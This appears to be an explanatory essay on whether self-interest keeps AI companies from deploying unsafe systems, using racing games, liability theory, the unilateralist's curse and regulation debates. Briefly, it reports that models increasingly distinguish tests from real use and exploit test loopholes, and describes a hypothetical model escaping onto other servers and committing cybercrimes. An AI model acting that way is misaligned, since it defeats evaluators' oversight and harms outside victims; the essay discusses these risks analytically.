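# Whether self-interest is enough to keep AI companies from deploying unsafe systems

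## What does the claim say, and what counts as enforcement?

Self-interested restraint is caution that a firm chooses because it expects caution to serve its long-run profit or survival. A disputed claim holds that such restraint will keep artificial intelligence (AI) companies from deploying unsafe systems, so no outside body needs to compel them. The claim mainly concerns the few companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated a plan for managing the risks of their strongest models in 2025. Most risk management remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

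In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit will slow their research to a safe pace without government intervention. People who answer that question often have different claims in mind.

### Three versions of the claim

The weak version is that self-interest produces some caution. Hardly anyone disputes this, since a company that could lose its customers or its whole business in an accident will spend something to prevent one. The strong version is that self-interest produces enough caution. The unaided version is that self-interest would produce enough caution even with no threat of law, whether from a regulator, a lawsuit, or a possible future statute passed after a scandal.

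Evidence for the weak version does not by itself support the other two. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that his company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The delay is an example of caution, but whether six weeks was enough depends on how dangerous the model would have been. It is also unclear whether the company would have waited if there were no courts or legislators.

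Releasing an AI system, or using it inside the company, is an unsafe deployment if the expected harm to everyone exceeds the expected benefit to everyone. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Caution is enough if it stops every unsafe deployment. It doesn't have to remove all risk.

A self-interested firm makes a similar calculation but counts only its own gains and losses. Suppose a company expects a new model to earn it $2 billion and bring its customers another $3 billion in benefits, but the model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, twice the total benefit, so the deployment is unsafe. But the company cannot lose more than it has. If it is worth $100 billion, its expected loss is $1 billion, half of what it expects to earn, so it releases the model. The other $9 billion of expected harm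 is an external cost, the part of a harm that falls on people other than the firm that causes it. The strong version of the claim fails in this example because the company releases an unsafe model, though the weak version still holds because the company would pay up to $1 billion to remove the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh deliberately leave external costs out of their model. A disaster affects their two firms only by permanently ending both firms' profits, so any restraint in the model comes from firms' fear of losing their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses.

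### One table, two games

A rival complicates the firm's calculation, because the result of holding back depends on what the rival does. The table below gives the payoffs for two firms, A and B, each of which can hold back or race, meaning develop or release as fast as possible and accept the added risk. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the numbers in the middle column to represent the case for racing, which it goes on to reject. Only the order of the numbers matters in that column. The right-hand column subtracts 2 from both firms' payoffs wherever at least one of them races, to represent the expected harm from a disaster that would hit both, whichever firm caused it.

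| What the firms do | Payoffs in the racing argument | Payoffs after a shared disaster cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 3 |
| A races, B holds back | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B −2 |
| A holds back, B races | A 0, B 4 | A −2, B 2 |
| Both race | A 2, B 2 | A 0, B 0 |

With the payoffs in the middle column, A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Both racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone.

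The shared disaster cost changes A's best reply to a cautious rival. If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A still does better by racing, which gets it 0 rather than −2. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each firm does best to hold back if it expects the other to do so. The two equilibria are both firms holding back and both racing. Any disaster cost above 1 changes the best reply, because a firm in the middle column gains only 1 by racing against a rival that holds back.

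An assurance game does not guarantee restraint, since each firm must trust the other. With the right-hand payoffs, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If a firm lost 10 instead of 2 by being left behind, the required confidence would rise to about 91%. This would still be an assurance game, but a small doubt about the rival could lead both firms to race.

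### Which table describes AI companies?

The usual argument for racing relies on the prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement around superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be "extremely unstable" because the incentive to break out and seize a decisive advantage is too great. Hunter Ash added in 2026 that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A state can own a bomb without firing it and can strike back if attacked. But on the view Ash is disputing, building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, so the loser has no chance to retaliate. He concluded that deterrence cannot work unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. Both writers had states in mind, while *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) argues similarly that a company that cuts its safety effort improves its chance of finishing first,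 which encourages competitors to cut theirs.

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes Aschenbrenner and Ash and replies to them with a small model, which its author applies to rival companies as well as to rival states. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. If one side builds it, there is a probability *q* that the builder loses control of it, in which case both sides suffer a loss of size *D*. Otherwise the builder gains *W* and the other side loses the same amount. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. Racing against a rival that has paused is then worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, and it beats pausing only if *q* is below

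*q\** = *W* / (*W* + *D*).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and an assurance game above it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the threshold at 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Ash's 50% follows only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the probability of doom at 10% or more. It argues that once each side is sure the other will comply, a treaty strictly speaking "doesn't need enforcement", and the hard part is verification and assurance.

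The loss from coming second does not appear in the formula, although fear of defeat drives most of the racing argument. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse. But defeat threatens a party only if its rival races, and racing is then the better reply in both games. Fear of defeat does raise the confidence each side needs before it holds back, as in the change from two-thirds to 91% above. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be right against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and add that a country's own racing makes its opponent more likely to race.

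The post's weak point, when applied to companies, is its ratio of *D* to *W*. Nine to one is modest for a person who expects to die in the disaster, or for a government that counts harm to its citizens, but it may be too high for a firm that counts only profit. A firm worth $100 billion today that would be worth $400 billion if it won has a *W* of $300 billion, a *D* of $100 billion, and a threshold of 75%. Any external cost that the firm leaves out of *D* raises the threshold, so the same danger can be an assurance game for the people who run a company and a prisoner's dilemma for the company as a profit-maximiser. Those people may have unusual stakes too. One reader replied to the post that for an individual decision-maker, rapid success could mean the difference between dying of old age and living for a very long time.

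Other researchers have reached the post's general conclusion for states. Katzke and Futerman (2025) describe the contest for superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI of a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, argues more cautiously that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under identifiable conditions. It leaves open whether those conditions hold today.

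These two games are not the only possibilities. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player earns 2 in a round when both develop unsafely and only 1 when both develop safely. Game theorists call this Deadlock, because neither player wants mutual restraint. But the risks add up over a whole race. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, so both do worse by being unsafe once the chance of ruin passes about 13%. A manager who judges one release at a time may therefore see a different game in the same facts than one who judges the whole race. The game also depends on the type of decision. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices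 as stag hunts.

The companies' behaviour cannot settle the question by itself. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace, who writes the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, points out that many people building AI very fast does not mean that doing so is the best selfish move. They may have misread their own interests, like cities hauling in wooden horses because other cities are doing it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether two firms race or pace depends on the degree of danger. Pacing means holding capability growth to the speed at which safety measures improve. The firms watch each other's progress, and the hazard (the rate at which a disaster would occur, given that it has not happened yet) never falls as the leading firm moves further ahead of safety. At a low hazard, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. At an intermediate hazard both are equilibria, and at a high hazard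 pacing is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. The low range is the problem for the strong version of the claim, because a danger too small to change the behaviour of two profit-seeking firms may still be far too large for everyone else.

### From prudence to law

Whether an AI model does harm depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, as Amodei (2026) puts it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Various arrangements fall between voluntary and required restraint. Enforcement counts as external when a body that the restrained firms do not control, such as a regulator or a court, imposes penalties or prohibitions.

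A firm's own prudence is at one end of the range. Amodei has long hoped to strengthen it through a "race to the top" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*), in which careful companies succeed commercially and others begin to compete on safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the mechanism as "market-like forces". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz doubts that this is enough, because Anthropic also has to race on capability to stay influential and because he considers the safety standard at the top of the industry badly inadequate.

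A firm may also hold back because it expects rivals to answer any acceleration with their own. This retaliation is a penalty, though no outside body imposes it. Fudenberg and Koh rely on this threat for part of their case, and its strength depends on the firms competing repeatedly. Ash's argument implies that the threat cannot work at the last stage of the race, when the loser has no time left to respond.

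A private agreement goes further if it carries penalties, such as a deposit that a firm forfeits when it breaks the terms. If a court would collect those penalties, the agreement uses external enforcement, even though the firms wrote the rules. The voluntary accord that several large technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has no such penalties. It commits them to internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside auditors and a board committee that reviews the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but lists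 open questions.

Agreements among competitors to slow down may also violate antitrust law, which restricts collusion. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials think existing law allows some safety cooperation and doubt that AI companies need a special exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one "a ruse".

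Public law is at the far end of the range, and by late 2026 several heads of AI companies were asking for it. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Critics of the industry who distrust him on other points agree with him here. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody can rely on the AI industry to rein itself in, and that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for outside monitors, work only because serious government penalties back them up. With the table's payoffs, a penalty of more than 2 on any firm that races would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. This is true in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, so firms would not need to know which one they are in.

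The main objection to new law is that it would protect companies that are already large. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because big laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that small developers cannot. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings from Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

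Not all of these critics believe in self-restraint. Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and both he and Trump have promised strict enforcement of existing law, according to Baker Botts. At most, they hold the strong version of the claim, in which courts and regulators still enforce existing law. The unaided version is hard to test on American companies because none of them has operated without those courts and regulators.

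## How careful would a firm be for its own sake if it had no rivals?

A firm with no rivals can take as long as it likes over safety, so any lack of caution must have a cause other than competition. The firm has to decide whether to release a product and how much to spend on making it safe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses the spending decision for anyone whose activity might injure other people.

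Let *x* be the amount spent on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, and *L* the harm an accident would do. The probability falls as spending rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The best level of care for everyone minimises the total cost, *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. At that level the last dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected harm:

−*p*′(*x*)*L* = 1.

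A profit-seeking firm makes the same calculation with its own loss, *V*, in place of *L*. If *V* is smaller than *L*, the firm spends too little on safety.

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of harm and the firm is worth $20 billion. The risk of an accident is 2%, and the firm can buy up to three safety measures, each of which costs $400 million and halves the remaining risk.

| Measure | Change in risk | Expected saving to everyone | Expected saving to the firm |
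|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% to 1% | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Second | 1% to 0.5% | $500 million | $100 million |
| Third | 0.5% to 0.25% | $250 million | $50 million |

The first two measures save society more than they cost, so the firm should buy them. But it buys neither, because even the first would save the firm only half its cost. Like the company facing a $1 trillion accident in the earlier example, the firm may also release a product it should abandon.

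### Owners can lose only what the firm is worth

The firm counts $20 billion instead of $100 billion because its owners can lose no more than that. Lawyers call a party judgment proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court orders. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility treats it as a loss of $100 million. It may therefore build the plant when it should not, and spend too little on running it safely.

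Shavell proved that under strict liability, where injurers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, those with assets below a certain level take no care. Above that level, care rises with assets. With the numbers in the table, only a firm worth more than $40 billion would buy the first measure, and only one worth more than $80 billion would buy the second.

A negligence rule works better. Under this rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so it can avoid liability entirely by meeting that standard. If the law required the first two measures, any firm worth more than $40 billion would buy both. The $20 billion firm would still buy neither, because they would cost $800 million and spare it an expected loss of only $400 million (2% of $20 billion).

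Both rules need a court to apply them. Without one, the firm would lose only its own damaged property and any business that customers took elsewhere. The example therefore applies to the strong version of the claim, and the unaided version would do worse.

Care costs a judgment-proof firm slightly less than the amount it spends, because if an accident happens, the firm would have lost that money to its victims anyway. This discount is small when accidents are rare. In the example, it reduces the effective cost of the first measure from $400 million to $396 million.

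Trout (2025) says in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that evidence from environmental accidents strongly supports the basic effect. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, also asked which AI developers could pay damages of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Using finances from mid-2025, he found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay, while startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money. Both companies' revenues were already growing quickly, so they are probably better able to pay now.

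Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that companies' inability to pay large damages is not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash. His argument relies on intuition, and whether it holds depends on the size of the accident. Damages of $1 trillion would exceed the net assets he reported for even the largest companies he examined.

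A firm that cares only about expected profit will not voluntarily insure against losses it would never have to pay, so someone outside the firm has to impose the remedies. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers requiring firms to hold more assets or buy insurance before they may take part in a dangerous activity.

### Disasters that come late

The example so far treats the accident as immediate. A firm gives less weight to a loss that lies further in the future. Economists represent this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff in the next period. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a loss of $20 billion in ten years counts as about $7 billion today, so the first safety measure is worth $70 million to the firm instead of $200 million. If society used a higher factor of 0.97, the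 $100 billion harm would count as about $74 billion, and the same measure would be worth $740 million to society.

Discounting shrinks the loss much less for a young company that expects most of its profits in the distant future. If nearly all its profits were due after the tenth year, a disaster in that year would destroy nearly all of its present value, so its owners have a selfish reason to care about a disaster ten years away. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue, according to Trout. This suggests that they were paying mainly for distant profits.

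A firm's managers may be less careful than its own interests warrant. Trout quotes John Downer's book *Rational Accidents*, which argues that managers stay in their posts for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter, so organisations struggle to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents. If a risk is spread evenly over ten years, a manager who leaves after three is present for less than a third of it. Pay can shorten managers' horizons further. A bonus tied to this year's profit falls when the company spends $400 million on safety, and preventing an accident adds nothing to it. Shares that a manager cannot sell for many years would have the opposite effect, as would a founder's large and lasting stake.

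A company that spends more than it earns also has to survive until its next funding round. Suppose paying for the first measure, or waiting for it to be ready, raised the chance of running out of money by three percentage points. For a firm worth $20 billion, this would add an expected loss of $600 million to the measure's $400 million cost. Trout cites one report that OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024, and he argues that a startup that fails to grow as promised can lose its backers. Managers may find that danger much easier to picture than a rare accident.

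Fear of bankruptcy can also make a firm more careful. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners lose their future profits as well as their current assets when a firm becomes insolvent. If a firm has little cash but expects future profits worth $20 billion, and an accident doing $5 billion of harm would bankrupt it, its owners stand to lose four times the harm and may take more care than society needs. In the model, care can be excessive when damages are the main threat to a firm's survival, but it falls below even the judgment-proof level when the main threat is poor profits. Studies have found that firms with low operating margins have less safe products or more workplace injuries. Trout notes that this fits the model but could have other causes, such as tight budgets.

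### Mistaken estimates and the unilateralist's curse

The calculations above use the true probability of an accident, but a real firm has to act on an estimate. A firm worth $50 billion would buy the first measure, which saves it $500 million. If it estimated the risk at half its true size, it would expect to save only $250 million and would not buy it. If it overestimated the risk, it would be too cautious.

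AI developers are likely to underestimate risk for several reasons. People often treat very small probabilities as zero, though they sometimes exaggerate them. Trout adds that founders of technology startups tend to be overconfident, and that venture capital rewards risky bets. A company soon learns its true rate of small, frequent accidents, but it may not learn that it has underestimated the risk of a catastrophe until one occurs. Testing before release does not fully solve this problem, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

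Mistakes become more serious when several developers can each release a similar system. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take an action that affects the rest. The curse is that if each acts on their own judgment, the action happens more often than it should, because the most optimistic member decides for all.

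Suppose a system is too dangerous to release, and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. A single developer would release it 10% of the time. With five developers whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, even if none of them is greedy or trying to beat the others. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar effect in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

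The 41% figure holds only if the developers' errors are independent. If they relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the chance of a release would fall back towards 10%. A sensible developer could also learn from the others. If four equally well-informed companies have examined a system and declined to release it, the fifth should suspect that its own estimate is too low. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the published version of the argument, proposes a principle to discourage acting alone in such cases.

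The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support this principle of conformity, and says that its proposers concede this. Conformity would have blocked good ideas as well as bad ones. The objection is strongest when others can reverse a mistake, and much weaker for an AI model whose files anyone can download, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

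### Disasters that reach the owners

Limited liability protects shareholders' houses and savings, but a disaster that killed everyone would kill them too. If the disaster would kill the founder, a founder who would give up $100 billion to stay alive would value the first safety measure at $1 billion, and would buy it even though the firm's finances alone would not justify it. This is the best reply to the judgment-proof argument, since Shavell's model includes only money. Trout similarly criticizes the standard model for leaving out everything an owner values besides present wealth.

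Even in the worst disasters, fear of death makes a founder more careful but doesn't make the founder count everyone else's death. A founder who accepts a 1% chance of dying in return for enormous success imposes the same chance on about eight billion other people, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The bet may be reasonable by the founder's own standards, but most of the others never agreed to it and would gain far less if it succeeded. Fear also depends on the founder believing in the danger, so mistaken estimates are still a problem.

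A disaster that ended the industry would destroy the firm but leave its owners alive. Trout compares it to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which public hostility and new regulation badly damaged the American nuclear industry's profits. But the end of the industry would cost the firm in the example $20 billion, the same as bankruptcy. Such a disaster matters mainly because it could wipe out the firm even if no victim ever won a lawsuit. To the extent that new regulation would cause the damage, it is also a threat of external enforcement.

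Neither threat does much to prevent smaller harms to outsiders. A firm has a commercial reason to avoid injuring its customers, who may stop buying its product, but outsiders have no business to withdraw. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes onto other companies' servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. If the damage came to $1 billion and a court made the developer pay, a firm worth $20 billion would bear the full cost and would have good reason to prevent it. If the victims could not prove who was responsible, the firm might lose very little. If the damage were $100 billion, the owners would survive and even a perfect court could recover only a fifth of it from the firm.

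## What does competition do to that care?

Safety measures take time as well as money, and a firm with rivals has less time to spare. A test that delays a product by three months may let a rival release first, so a measure that would be worthwhile for a lone firm may not be worthwhile for a firm with competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a common name for the time and money spent on safety, the "alignment tax", and cites the closing of safety teams at major AI laboratories as evidence that developers are cutting this spending to go faster. But a company without rivals might also close such a team to save money. Economic models cannot explain any particular closure, but they can show the effect of competition by itself, because economists can add rivals to a model and hold everything else fixed.

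### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

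A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company's enmity depends mostly on how much it would lose by coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* suggests that firms may prefer a rival's win to a disaster if being first brings only a modest advantage, or if a disaster would damage the wider economy.

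A lone team would choose complete safety, since it could gain nothing by cutting corners. Now suppose there are two teams, neither of which knows anything about either team's capability, and both choose the same safety level *s*. Each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its own success is worth *s* on average and the rival's is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

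*s* = μ / (2*e*).

If this is more than 1, both teams choose complete safety. If μ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Neither team has improved its chances of winning, because each would also win half the time if both chose complete safety.

With *n* teams, the 2 in the formula becomes *n*. Each team starts with only a one in *n* chance of winning, so it loses less by lowering safety, but its gain from doing so stays the same. Higher enmity raises that gain, while a higher μ reduces it because lowering safety seldom changes which team wins when capabilities differ widely.

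The formulas also cover teams that know more about each other. Each later row of the table changes one thing from the first row.

| Case | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if all teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

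Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak gambles by cutting its safety further than a strong team does. When every team knows every capability, the risk depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*, so its AI would work with a probability of at most *s* − Δ. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore unattractive only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster.

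In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) object that this result depends on the smallest lead deciding the race. In their two-party version, a lead improves the chance of winning but does not guarantee a win. Public knowledge then leads rivals to cut corners if they find they are close, and to compete less if they find they are far apart. Once luck plays a large enough part, the second effect is stronger, and public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge. Their version is probably closer to AI development, where nobody can be sure that a slightly better team will finish first.

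In Emery and colleagues' model, the losers' systems can also cause disasters. This generally makes the race more dangerous, partly because the losers tend to be weaker teams that have cut more corners. Each team can also rely on the others' precautions instead of taking its own.

### How far will two firms push?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety once, and nothing can go wrong until the race is over. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the danger builds as the technology advances. Two firms develop at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone, and it disappears only when both have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has built, although a rival that continues takes some of those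 earnings.

A firm weighs the growth in its profits against the risk of losing them. If another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3%, the firm would continue with a 2% chance of destroying them but would prefer to stop with a 4% chance. Fudenberg and Koh use this test to find lower and upper bounds on how far firms develop the technology.

The lower bound is the point at which a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival has made no progress. The upper bound is the point at which a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and wrongly assumed the rival would stay where it is. Such a firm overestimates how much it would gain by pulling ahead, so if even it wants to stop, continuing alone is not worthwhile for any firm.

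In one example, customers shift towards the more advanced firm. With one set of illustrative values, the lower bound is about 1.9 units of technology and the upper bound is about 3.5, where the hazard is nearly twice as high as at the lower bound. If customers did not respond to technology, both bounds would be about 1.0. Competition for customers therefore pushes the technology further, but only up to a limit.

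The upper bound holds if each firm sees at once when the other stops, and if both firms know that both are rational. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to go on. But both bounds leave out harm to people outside the firms, so even stopping at the lower bound may mean going much too far for everyone else.

If the rival learns about the stop only after a delay, the firm that stops first loses business to a rival that is still advancing, and it remains exposed to any disaster the rival causes. If the delay is long enough, each firm does better to continue for as long as the other does. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, in which a disaster is certain to happen eventually.

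In the worked example, this happens only if the delay averages more than 15 periods, which is a long time when the hazard is high enough to cause a disaster after one period on average. Stopping first is worthwhile even if the rival reacts slowly, since a reaction at any point before a disaster would save both firms. If the hazard were 0.6 per period instead of 1, the limit would fall from 15 periods to 7. So slow observation does more harm when the danger is moderate, although firms with perfect observation would stop at once at either hazard.

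With shorter delays, both firms in the example eventually stop, but each still wants the other to stop first. Economists call this a war of attrition. The firms go past the upper bound while they wait. When they get news quickly, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

Doubts about the rival's rationality can do more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be irrational and never stop. In the same example, if news takes two periods to arrive on average, every equilibrium ends in disaster when each firm thinks its rival is less than about 9% likely to be rational. Between about 9% and 17%, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17%, there is always some chance that two rational firms will stop, and the lower bound on that chance rises as they become more confident that the other is rational.

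When firms distrust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could make the race worse. If each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, they can still stop together when news that a rival has stopped takes more than 2.3 periods on average to arrive. With a shorter delay, each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so they no longer stop together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods.

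### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Splitting an industry into more firms can reduce safety even if its total resources stay the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. In the model, when more firms share the same total, the industry puts more of it into speed and less into safety, and the risk of doom rises.

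A simplified contest shows why this might happen. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's spending on speed, which starts at $100 billion. A lone firm is certain to win, so it cannot improve its odds by spending more. If one of two equal firms moves $1 billion from safety to speed, its chance rises from 50% to 50.5%, a proportional gain of 1%. With ten equal firms, the same move raises a firm's chance from 10% to 10.9%, a gain of 9%. A firm in the ten-way race also has less reason to worry about its own weaker safety, because nine times out of ten another firm's system will come first.

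Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This is a serious problem for the strong version of the claim. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

Having fewer firms is one possible remedy. In the model, limits on resources, ways for firms to bind themselves, and a cautious public competitor can each improve welfare too, but only in some settings. Most of these remedies require someone outside the firms to act.

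### How much of the race comes from the prize?

Competing firms may go too fast because speed helps them win, or because part of the danger they create falls on their rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two causes. In its model, three firms go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable, uses 5% for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. A catastrophe at any firm wipes out all three.

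The hazard rises with how capable the models are and how fast they improve, and it falls as safety researchers learn more. A year of safety research at the standard rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. If the firms slow down, they reach each dangerous stage knowing more about safety, but they also spend longer there. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month". A value of 1% means the total hazard falls by 0.01, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

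Under a common rule, a single limit that binds every competing firm, all three firms slow down together. This does not change who wins, so the only drawback of delay is that the rewards come later. Gan sets that loss at 0.25% a month, so another month of delay is worthwhile under the rule whenever it cuts the hazard by more than 0.25%.

Now suppose each firm decides alone, and arriving early doesn't improve its chance of winning. A month of delay still loses the firm 0.25%, but when only one of the three firms slows down, the hazard falls by only a third as much as when all three do. The firm therefore accepts the delay only if a month of delay by all three would be worth at least 0.75% to it. Its caution would also protect the other two firms, but it doesn't benefit from that, so the danger it adds for them by going faster is an externality.

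The prize raises the required value much further. Gan assumes a commercial prize worth as much as the three firms' other assets combined, and each month of lead multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A firm one year ahead of two level rivals would win 55% of the time instead of a third. When the three are level, a month of delay reduces a firm's expected payoff by 2.5% because it is less likely to win, and receiving the reward later brings the loss to 2.75%. Since the firm's delay removes only a third of the danger, the value of a month must be three times that loss, or about 8.3%, before the firm will wait.

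| Situation | Value of a month needed to accept delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each firm counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

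Removing the reward for speed first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If firms already count all the danger they add, removing the reward closes the remaining 39%. Gan reports an average of 65% over the two orders. The order matters because the two causes, the reward for speed and the danger firms ignore, multiply each other. A firm that counts only a third of the danger gives every reason to hurry, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger.

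### What the numbers depend on

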